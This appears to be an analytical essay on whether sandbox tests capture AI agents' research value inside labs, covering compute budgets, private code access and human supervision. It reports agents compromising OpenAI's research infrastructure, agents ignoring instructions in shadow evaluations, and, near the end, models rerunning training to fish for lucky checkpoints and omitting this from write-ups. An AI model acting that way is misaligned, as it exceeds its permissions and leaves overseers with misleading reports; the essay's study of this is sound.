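| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

A tester who stopped after a day would have missed half of what Claude Fable 5 achieved and would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol Pro above Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 finished well ahead. Bespoke Labs also found that the ranking of models changed with the time allowed in AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 research tasks that each last 24 hours.

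The final figures probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising after a day. The result for Kimi K3 also comes from Prime Intellect's own agent program, and the same model closed 46% of the difference with a different agent program. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

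Models ranked in almost the same order when Prime Intellect compared them after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal hours, so time alone doesn't explain the differences between them. Weaker models dropped ideas after one bad run, or blamed them for crashes that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, and retried failed ideas when the rest of the script had changed. They got more information from the same GPUs, so the value of experiment compute depends on the model that uses it.

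Claude Fable 5's longest run used about 1,670 GPU-hours. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI's published test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a NanoGPT task used one H100 for less than a day, or at most 24 GPU-hours. An outside company gave an agent about seventy times as much experiment compute as a frontier lab used in its own test, if we ignore the difference between the two chips. If a model keeps improving for days, a low score in such a short test offers little reassurance.

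### FrontierML's wallets

FrontierML, which Induction Labs published in October 2026, directly varies how much money an agent can spend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes 21 tasks in six areas, including language-model training, vision and audio, and computer use. The agent gets 12 hours on a machine without GPUs, a few examples for checking its work, and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for training compute and data. It has to decide what to train and where to rent the hardware. It then hands in a working model, which the testers run on a separate H100 with examples the agent has never seen.

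In one task that involved generating screenshots, the best agent trained an existing image model further. Other agents did well by having a language model write a program that drew the picture. This freedom to choose an approach makes FrontierML closer to research than a contest with one script, because an agent can waste its whole budget on a bad plan. In 28% of runs, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

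The table combines figures from Clark with the $50 score in EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026).

| Who did the work | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | – | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained 7.0 points when its budget rose from $10 to $50, and another 6.4 when it rose to $200. Both gains come to about 3 points per doubling, so the score was still rising steadily at the largest budget, and the test doesn't show where it would level off. But the gain per dollar shrank rapidly, from about 0.18 points between $10 and $50 to about 0.04 between $50 and $200.

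With $200, Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than the human researcher with $10, so a twentyfold budget made up for the difference in skill. It also gained more from the larger budget than the human did (13.4 points against 10.1). On RE-Bench, people had overtaken agents as budgets grew. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that this pattern has reversed, and $200 is a small budget for research. Still, there is no sign in FrontierML's results that a strong agent runs out of uses for money before a person does.

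Kimi K3.1 Pro gained less than one point each time its budget per task doubled. At that rate, which surely wouldn't hold indefinitely, it would need about $20 million per task to match what Claude Opus 5.5 achieved with $10. Extra spending is a poor substitute for a better model here, and a lab that raised its agents' budgets would gain much more if it also had the strongest model.

A lab also has more than one problem to work on. Spending $10 on each of FrontierML's 21 tasks costs $210 and gives Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 45.4 points across them, while spending $200 on a single task gives 58.8 points on that task. A lab with many small problems can therefore get a lot from a large total budget even if the returns on each problem fall quickly. A test that keeps raising an agent's budget for one script would not measure this.

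### A day's spending at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on agents, valued at the API prices that outside developers pay. The 90th percentile was more than $7,000 a day. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. According to the investor Tunguz, the median was $14 a day in late March.

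Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, about half of the $300,000 that METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. At $7,000 a day, it would come to $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's actual costs may be much lower. The Rundown AI points out that the company hasn't disclosed what it pays to run the models internally.

These sums look much larger than the cost of a benchmark run, though the ratio is hard to estimate. When METR tested DeepSeek-R1 on a larger set of tasks that included those in RE-Bench, it limited each run to 8 million tokens. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, a run that reached the limit would cost $40. The median OpenAI researcher's daily inference use would then equal 15 such runs, and the 90th-percentile researcher's would equal 175.

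This comparison is rough, and not only because the price is invented. Many runs would have cost less than the limit. The same spending would also accomplish more with a 2026 model, because each token does more than one from DeepSeek-R1. Most importantly, a researcher gives agents many jobs in a day. If the median researcher hands out twelve, each gets $50, hardly more than the test run. At the 90th percentile, twelve jobs would get almost $600 each. Sandbox tests may therefore provide nearly as much inference as an ordinary job gets in a lab, but far less than the heaviest users spend.

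FrontierML's wallets are spent mainly on experiments, whereas OpenAI's figures cover only the agents' own tokens, so the two aren't comparable. OpenAI hasn't published what the experiments cost. In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the total cost. If the same share held for OpenAI's median researcher, $600 of inference a day would imply $1,400 to $5,400 of experiments. This estimate would be too high because METR's agents were wasteful, but too low because experiments on frontier models cost far more than those on METR's model, which trains in under two minutes.

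OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, so 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours. That is roughly equivalent to each researcher having one agent that runs day and night, or four agents that each run for a little over six hours. The figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends the night on a useless idea counts the same as one that spends it solving a problem.

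The number of experiments per active experimenter is a better measure of work done, although many of the experiments may be small or fail. In August 2026 this number was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

### When small experiments mislead

So far, larger compute budgets have mostly raised scores, which suggests that a test run on a small budget understates what a lab could achieve. But some of the most impressive results come from experiments that need little compute, and they may not hold for the compute-intensive models a lab cares about.

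Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

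Anthropic concludes that Claude has become superhuman at this kind of work. The improvement over eleven months is very large, and experiment compute probably contributed little to it. Prime Intellect reports that Anthropic's in-house research test, which is probably the same task, runs on a machine without GPUs. Without a figure for what people could reach in a week or a month, we can't tell how far a result of 52 times exceeds human performance.

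How much a model can speed up code also depends on how much the code has already been improved. A person can make Anthropic's code 4 times as fast in a working day, so it must have had a lot of room for improvement. Dozens of people have worked on the NanoGPT contest script over two years, and METR estimates that a further 1% improvement takes 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 improved that script by about 1.5%. Experts have also spent years improving the code that trains frontier models, so the NanoGPT result is probably the better guide to it, even though the contest's model is tiny.

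Anthropic's second example is closer to open-ended research. In a project published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on a problem from AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers can imitate the situation by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. They then measure how much of the strong model's extra ability survives:

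share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does alone. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a result of 70 means the method recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. On the example's scale, the researchers would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, although people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

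However, the agents had more to work with. They used about $18,000 in computing power and 800 hours in total, ten times what two people work between them in a 40-hour week. Anthropic doesn't report how the people would have done with ten times as long, so the comparison is better evidence of what a well-funded group of agents can achieve than of whether agents or people are better researchers. It is still a good example of how a lab could use agents, since $18,000 would be a trivial expense for Anthropic.

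But the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic offers to customers. Someone who saw only the 97% would have overestimated what the agents had contributed to Anthropic's real work. An agent that tries hundreds of variations against one score will tend to find methods that suit that setup, and some of these will fail on a larger model. The more small experiments it can run, the more such methods it can find.

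Experiment compute becomes expensive when a lab checks small-scale results at full scale. METR notes that the value of a new pre-training method for a frontier model may not be clear until the lab has spent millions of dollars. Suppose agents produce a hundred promising small-scale results at $18,000 each, one in ten works on a large model, and each large test costs $1 million. Producing the results costs $1.8 million, but testing them all to find the ten that work costs $100 million. Faster or cheaper agents would barely reduce the total, while better predictions of which results will hold up could reduce it a great deal.

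Some research doesn't need this much computing power. METR expects that improvements to post-training and to the efficiency of running a model can often be checked with little compute, and that small trial runs can rule out some of the risk in pre-training. Testing an agent in a sandbox with a few GPUs may therefore be a fair guide to its value for post-training work but a poor guide to its value for pre-training.

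### When a lab cuts its own computing

A lab's agents don't always get as much computing power as the lab could give them. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its training environments run. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused this training for its latest models intended for release.

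OpenAI imposed more restrictions on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that its new Astra model might have cyber capabilities that its safety policy classes as critical. Staff could run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

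These percentages also show roughly how much of the computing power Astra had been using. If *A* is the amount that Astra-class models had before the change and *O* is the amount that other models had, then

0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. Most of the GPUs that Astra lost went straight to other work. The starting point was unusual, though, because in the weeks before 7 August most of Astra's share had gone to testing the new safety and security measures.

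A test of a model under a lab's ordinary conditions therefore needs to specify the date of those conditions. The median OpenAI researcher's inference budget grew about fortyfold between late March and mid-August, and that summer the company's strongest model lost more than half of its GPUs in a week. A test that copied OpenAI's conditions in early July would have given Astra more freedom than it had a month later.

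OpenAI's restrictions limited what staff could do with Astra but hardly reduced the total computing power used in the training work the company analysed. Researchers found other uses for the GPUs and could continue with less capable models that were easier to get permission to use. How much research OpenAI lost depends on how much better Astra was than the models that replaced it, which GPU counts don't measure.

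## Private code, internal tools and early models

How much an agent achieves with a given amount of computing power depends on what it can read, what it can operate and which model it runs on. Even with plenty of GPUs, it can waste most of them on ideas the lab has already rejected. An agent inside a lab may have everything in the table below, while an outside tester can usually offer none of it. The table's phases are from Epoch AI.

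| What a lab agent can reach | Phase | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| The training codebase | Build | The agent edits the code that the lab really uses, so nobody has to rewrite its change for the next run |
| Records of past experiments | Decide, Design | It skips ideas that have already failed and starts from the best known settings |
| Internal documents and chat | Run, Analyse | It finds a known error and its fix without waiting for a colleague |
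| Access to the computing cluster | Run | It starts, watches and restarts jobs itself |
| A model not yet released | All | It needs fewer attempts |
| A model with fewer refusals | Mostly Build and Analyse, in safety and security work | Nobody has to reword a request or take over when a filter blocks it |

Records save the most money where experiments are expensive. In the earlier example, the agent made forty tries at about $2.50 each, of which about $2 was GPU time and 50 cents was tokens. If the lab's records ruled out fifteen of those tries, they would save $37.50. On a model that costs a thousand times as much to train, each try would use $2,000 of GPU time and still about 50 cents of tokens, so skipping fifteen would save about $30,000. But records of old failures can mislead, because an idea that failed on last year's model may work on this year's. The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's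 runs gained by retrying failed ideas after the rest of the script had changed.

A case from OpenAI shows what access to a cluster adds. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from one researcher's prompt. The prompt covered the training settings, the choice of GPUs, the launch scripts and checks on the run. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Most of these steps don't exist in a sandbox with one GPU. But much of the recipe was presumably already in OpenAI's code, so the case is better evidence that an agent can operate a lab's training systems than that it can invent a training method.

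### The lead from unreleased models

Sol probably did this work before the public could use it, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Sol and Luna as launching together in July. The Decoder also reports that Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of research tasks. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 at that time would have measured a score 16 points lower, even with an exact copy of the tasks.

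Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is about 8.3 points a month, so a lab that used each new model two months before outsiders would be about 17 points ahead on such tasks. This rough estimate assumes that the improvement came steadily and entirely from better models. But staff may also have learned to write better requests, and a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

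A lab doesn't always let its researchers use a new model as soon as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, then a period of restricted deployment before wider use by staff as a coding agent. Some of the lead time therefore passes before most researchers benefit. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use and alerts people who can stop a job.

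Fewer refusals probably add little to ordinary AI research, because public models readily help with training code. They matter more in security work. For example, a lab testing whether its agents could break out of a sandbox needs a model that won't refuse to try. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives selected defenders a less restricted service. In one test, this service raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching software flaws to 100% for both Astra and Sol.

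### Reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Lab agents usually have several of these affordances at once, so the companies' own reports show the combined effect but not what each one adds.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. This is good evidence that an agent can write acceptable code inside a large private codebase, but much weaker evidence of how much human work the agent replaced. If a team's engineers write 100 lines a day and agents add another 400, the agents write 80% of the code even though the engineers write as much as before.

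Some of the added code comes from work that people would otherwise have skipped. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done (Anthropic, 2025). Examples included tidying up badly structured code and building small dashboards. Such work may be useful, but it does not necessarily lead to better models.

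An example closer to the feared speed-up began when a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and found that a single obscure debugging flag caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast.

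The case depended on cluster access because the evidence was in the live jobs. It also suited an agent well, because there were many settings to try and each test had a clear result, since the job either crashed or didn't. Anthropic chose the example, and nobody ran the same investigation without Claude, so the ratio may not be typical.

OpenAI has evidence of many smaller cases. It reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support. To its knowledge, the questions have not moved to another channel where people answer. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Over the same months, agents gave more technical help and did more monitoring of runs. OpenAI thinks this happened because coding agents are good at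 troubleshooting its research infrastructure.

That explanation is plausible. In Anthropic's interviews, staff likewise said they now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. But a count of posts doesn't show whether the agents' answers were right, or how long researchers spent getting them. Better infrastructure or more private messages between colleagues would also lower the count. OpenAI itself calls the reports from colleagues anecdotal.

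An agent that can search a support channel benefits from the answers experts have written there. If researchers stop asking questions in the channel, experts will write fewer answers, and agents may have less information to use when the infrastructure later changes. None of the published data test this.

### Tests made from a lab's own past work

A lab can build tests from its own past work. For an old code change, testers restore the codebase to its state just before the change, describe what the change should do, and run hidden checks on the agent's version. For an old research problem, they restore the code and logs from when the team was stuck and ask the agent what caused the problem, which the team has since worked out. The agent works with real private material, and the answers aren't on the internet.

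OpenAI built Monorepo-Bench from internal code changes and OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) from problems that had held up its researchers. According to the Astra card, OpenAI replaced both because models were getting close to the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench, and because a review found that some OPQA problems were unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. The card doesn't say what those conditions lacked. Perhaps the researchers who first solved these problems had rerun a job or asked a colleague, and the agent could do neither. Whatever the reason, a low OPQA score partly reflected the unsolvable problems, so it would have understated what a model could do inside OpenAI.

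The replacement for OPQA, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Six of its tasks require the model to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI considers this a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that would indicate "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category in its safety policy. If we treat the bugs as a random sample of OpenAI's bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

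The share of bugs solved doesn't tell us how much time a lab would save. Suppose each of the 41 bugs takes a person 16 hours, or 656 hours in total, and that the agent spends two hours on each. People then have to solve only the nine that defeat the agent:

41 × 2 + 9 × 16 = 226 hours

That is 2.9 times as fast, if we count the agent's hours like a person's and if everyone can see at once which diagnoses are wrong. But the bugs that defeat the agent are probably harder. If those nine take 40 hours each and the other 32 take 9.25, the total without the agent is still 656 hours, but with it the total is

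41 × 2 + 9 × 40 = 442 hours

Now the lab is only about 1.5 times as fast with the same score of 78%.

The test also includes only bugs that someone noticed and solved, so it can't include one that made a model slightly worse for months but that nobody traced. In most of the tasks, the agent also knows that something is wrong, whereas a researcher may spend days wondering whether a poor result comes from a bug or a bad idea.

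OpenAI's KernelGen 1P tests another kind of private knowledge by having agents write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. Outsiders don't have this hardware, so a model can't rely much on public examples and has to learn from the reference material in the sandbox. The card describes Astra's performance as strong. The other three tests in the suite use public material, such as competitions from the data science site Kaggle, and two of them give the agent a single H100. The suite therefore copies parts of the internal baseline, but no single test combines private code, large experiments and a free choice of what to work on.

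Anthropic has run a similar check on its own past code changes. Claude now reviews proposed changes before staff merge them, and Anthropic found that the same review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public service claude.ai. We can't tell from this how many false alarms Claude would also have raised, each of which would have taken engineers time to check.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

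Working in a large codebase also requires knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a function may look unused although another team depends on it, or a test may fail every Monday for a harmless reason. Developers who know these things can work around them, but an agent has to find out or be told.

The best-known evidence that this can cancel the benefit of AI is a METR experiment with tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was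 allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The trial measured the change in time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24%, and after the study they believed that AI had saved them 20%. The measured result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had made them slower. The raw difference was even larger, at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using forecasts that the developers had made before the coin flip.

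Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, several of which concern the codebase. Developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best. They reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects and didn't use important unwritten knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The sample was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

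A frontier lab resembles these projects in that its engineers know a large codebase well. The open-source projects may have been better represented in the models' training data than a lab's private code is, because models are commonly trained on public code. But lab staff have much more practice with agents than the developers in the trial, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before. Anthropic points out in its 2025 report that the conditions linked to the slowdown match the tasks its staff said they don't give to Claude. Developers in the trial could also choose not to use AI on a task, but they had little reason to avoid it because they expected it to help.

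METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the estimated change in time was −18% for the returning developers (from −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (from −15% to +9%). The estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

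An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can change a trial's result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six, so it saves 20 of 100 hours, or 20%. If she keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks and measures a saving of 5 hours out of 70, or 7%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developers could thus partly predict where AI would help, and the tasks they held back were probably among those where it would have helped most.

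Asking people directly avoids this problem, but people can misjudge how AI affects their work, and developers in the first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. In METR's May survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. These were different people, and value isn't the same as speed. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

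### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Automatic scoring misses some of the work that a mature codebase requires. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone, and its code passed the project's hidden tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

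METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each submission that had passed. The original developers had needed about 1.3 hours for a whole task, so roughly a third of the work remained after a submission passed. The repair estimate is a rough judgement by METR staff who hadn't written the code. In several runs, which METR excluded, the agent found the human solution on GitHub. That couldn't happen with a lab's private code. A careless test on public code could therefore overstate an agent's ability by counting unfinished work as a success and by including runs in which the agent found the answer.

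A larger study put the question to the people who decide what gets merged. In March, METR (2026) reported on four maintainers from three open-source projects, who reviewed 296 code changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had in fact merged, and METR didn't tell them which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's result by this figure:

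adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On this scale, the automatic scores were about 24 points too high on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, while others broke other code in the project or didn't solve the problem.

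The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines. Larger changes can conflict with the rest of a codebase in more ways.

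Automatic tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out that developers of open-source projects write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. When METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one in only 1 of 27 tasks. In those three projects, at least, most scoring errors favoured the models.

Anthropic's experience suggests that newer models have narrowed the gap. Many, though not all, of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They are judging their own company's product, but they also have to work with the code afterwards.

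### Which tasks gain from private access

It makes sense to give a task to an agent if

time to explain + time to check + time to repair < time to do it yourself

where all four are a person's time. The costs on the left explain how the first METR trial could find a slowdown even though agents often got the main part of a task right. METR estimated that the 15 submissions it read needed 42 minutes of repair on average, including those that had failed. A developer who would take 78 minutes by hand then has 36 minutes left in which to explain the task, wait for the agent and understand its code. On unfamiliar code that may be enough. But a developer who has worked on a project for five years may take much less than 78 minutes.

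Access to private documents, chat and records mainly reduces the time people spend explaining context to a model, and it doesn't help with knowledge that exists only in people's heads. In 2025 an Anthropic engineer described this as the "cold start problem". Claude lacked so much of what he knew about his team's code that doing the task himself was quicker than writing the perfect prompt. Another engineer usually didn't use Claude for anything that took less than ten minutes.

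A lab can write down how its code works once and use the notes for many tasks. If writing them takes 20 hours and they save 15 minutes of explanation per task, the lab recovers the time after 80 tasks. A volunteer project might take months to complete that many tasks, but a lab with thousands of agents could do so in a day. The notes go out of date as the code changes, though agents could help to maintain them. Unwritten knowledge is therefore probably a smaller obstacle in a lab that relies heavily on agents than it was in METR's trial.

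Private access helps most when the answer is somewhere in the lab's files or machines and a quick check can confirm it. Debugging is the clearest case, and it was the most common daily use of Claude in Anthropic's 2025 survey (55% of staff), followed by understanding existing code (42%). Private access also helps with large numbers of similar repairs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, largely because learning other people's code well enough to fix it takes so long. An agent without access to that code couldn't have made the fixes, and the falling error rate showed that they worked.

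Throwaway research code is another good fit. It can be ugly and undocumented as long as the experiment is valid, so the standards that the submissions to the open-source projects failed to meet hardly apply. One Anthropic engineer sent such code "straight to Claude" but did conceptually difficult work himself. So the METR studies are a better guide to a lab's core training code, which many teams share and have to maintain, than to a quick experiment.

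The gain on changes to that core code is most likely to disappear when the person who would otherwise do the work knows the code well, the change is small, and a mistake would be expensive or hard to notice. Design decisions are harder still to delegate. Anthropic's staff mostly kept them in 2025 because they depend on taste and on knowledge of the organisation, such as which team will need the result and what the next large model is supposed to do. An agent can't find this in the company's documents if the people involved haven't decided it yet.

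## Help from staff: direction, correction and review

If nobody has made a decision yet, it won't be in the lab's files, and someone on the staff has to make it. Anthropic thinks people are still better than Claude at choosing which problems matter, recognising dead ends and deciding which results to trust. A researcher uses these skills at different points in a job, directing an agent before it starts, correcting it while it works and reviewing the result it reports.

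### One job from start to finish

Suppose a lab's small test model has become worse at arithmetic since the last training run, and a researcher would need six hours to find out why. She has two other problems she could give to an agent, but she chooses this one because the next large training run will use the same settings. She spends ten minutes writing down what changed between the two runs and specifying that an answer must identify a change that, when undone, restores the score in more than one run.

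After an hour and a half, the agent has found some badly formatted sums in the new training data and started to clean all of it. She remembers that an earlier model learned from the same sums without trouble, and tells the agent to look elsewhere. This takes five minutes. Late in the day, the agent reports that a higher learning rate caused the drop. It has tested this only once, so she asks for four more runs, reads the results and accepts the explanation. The review takes half an hour.

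She has spent 45 minutes on a six-hour job. Without her direction, the agent might have solved a problem that could wait. Without the correction, it would have spent the afternoon cleaning harmless data. Without the review, the lab might have changed a large training run because of one lucky result.

Tests that people call unaided usually withhold only part of this help, the five-minute correction from staff. People still have to choose the task and decide how to score it, as they did for Anthropic's agents in the project on weak models supervising strong ones.

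### Six days without a supervisor

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, withheld almost all correction in what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a good research paper that isn't public yet. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's attempt as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the researchers can judge the attempt in detail because they have spent months on the question.

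The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One paper's question was whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other's was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

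The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for tokens, a separate allowance for GPUs, its own computer and full internet access. Each agent could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the agent program, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

The authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

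The agents could handle the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were similar to the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents responded badly when early tests of those ideas gave poor results. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and never fundamentally changed its approach in the more than a hundred hours it had left. Both agents finished with over half of their token budget unspent.

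A supervisor could have told the agents on the first day that their datasets were too small to rule anything out. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether this would have helped, and their results give some support to both answers. The AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But they listed these faults among numerous minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight, whereas a person could have told the agents which ones mattered.

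On the other hand, the agents already had plenty of criticism and used it badly. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. If an agent treated a researcher's correction the same way, five minutes of her time wouldn't save the project.

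Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex, to check whether the first program had held Claude back. Most of the same failures appeared. Sol did find a real dataset, but it spent almost all of its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving very little for writing the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. But the outcome wasn't obvious beforehand. Twelve collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on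 errors they couldn't resolve.

### A training method the agents hadn't seen

InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test from October 2026, uses a score instead of the expert reviewers. According to Owen, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the gains from their techniques with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

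On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from repeating runs until one scored well. With equal training time and no repeats, Sol achieved 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods Sol had copied. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They reran almost identical training runs, which meant that chance would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten will average about 1.5σ above the true mean. Someone who saw only the best score would mistake this difference for progress. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol didn't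 mention them.

People therefore had to check every claim. The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest than Epoch AI's, and dropped attractive findings when further tests contradicted them. This may be because they were writing for critical reviewers, while Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat. The team behind the shadow evaluations still spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to judge their work, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

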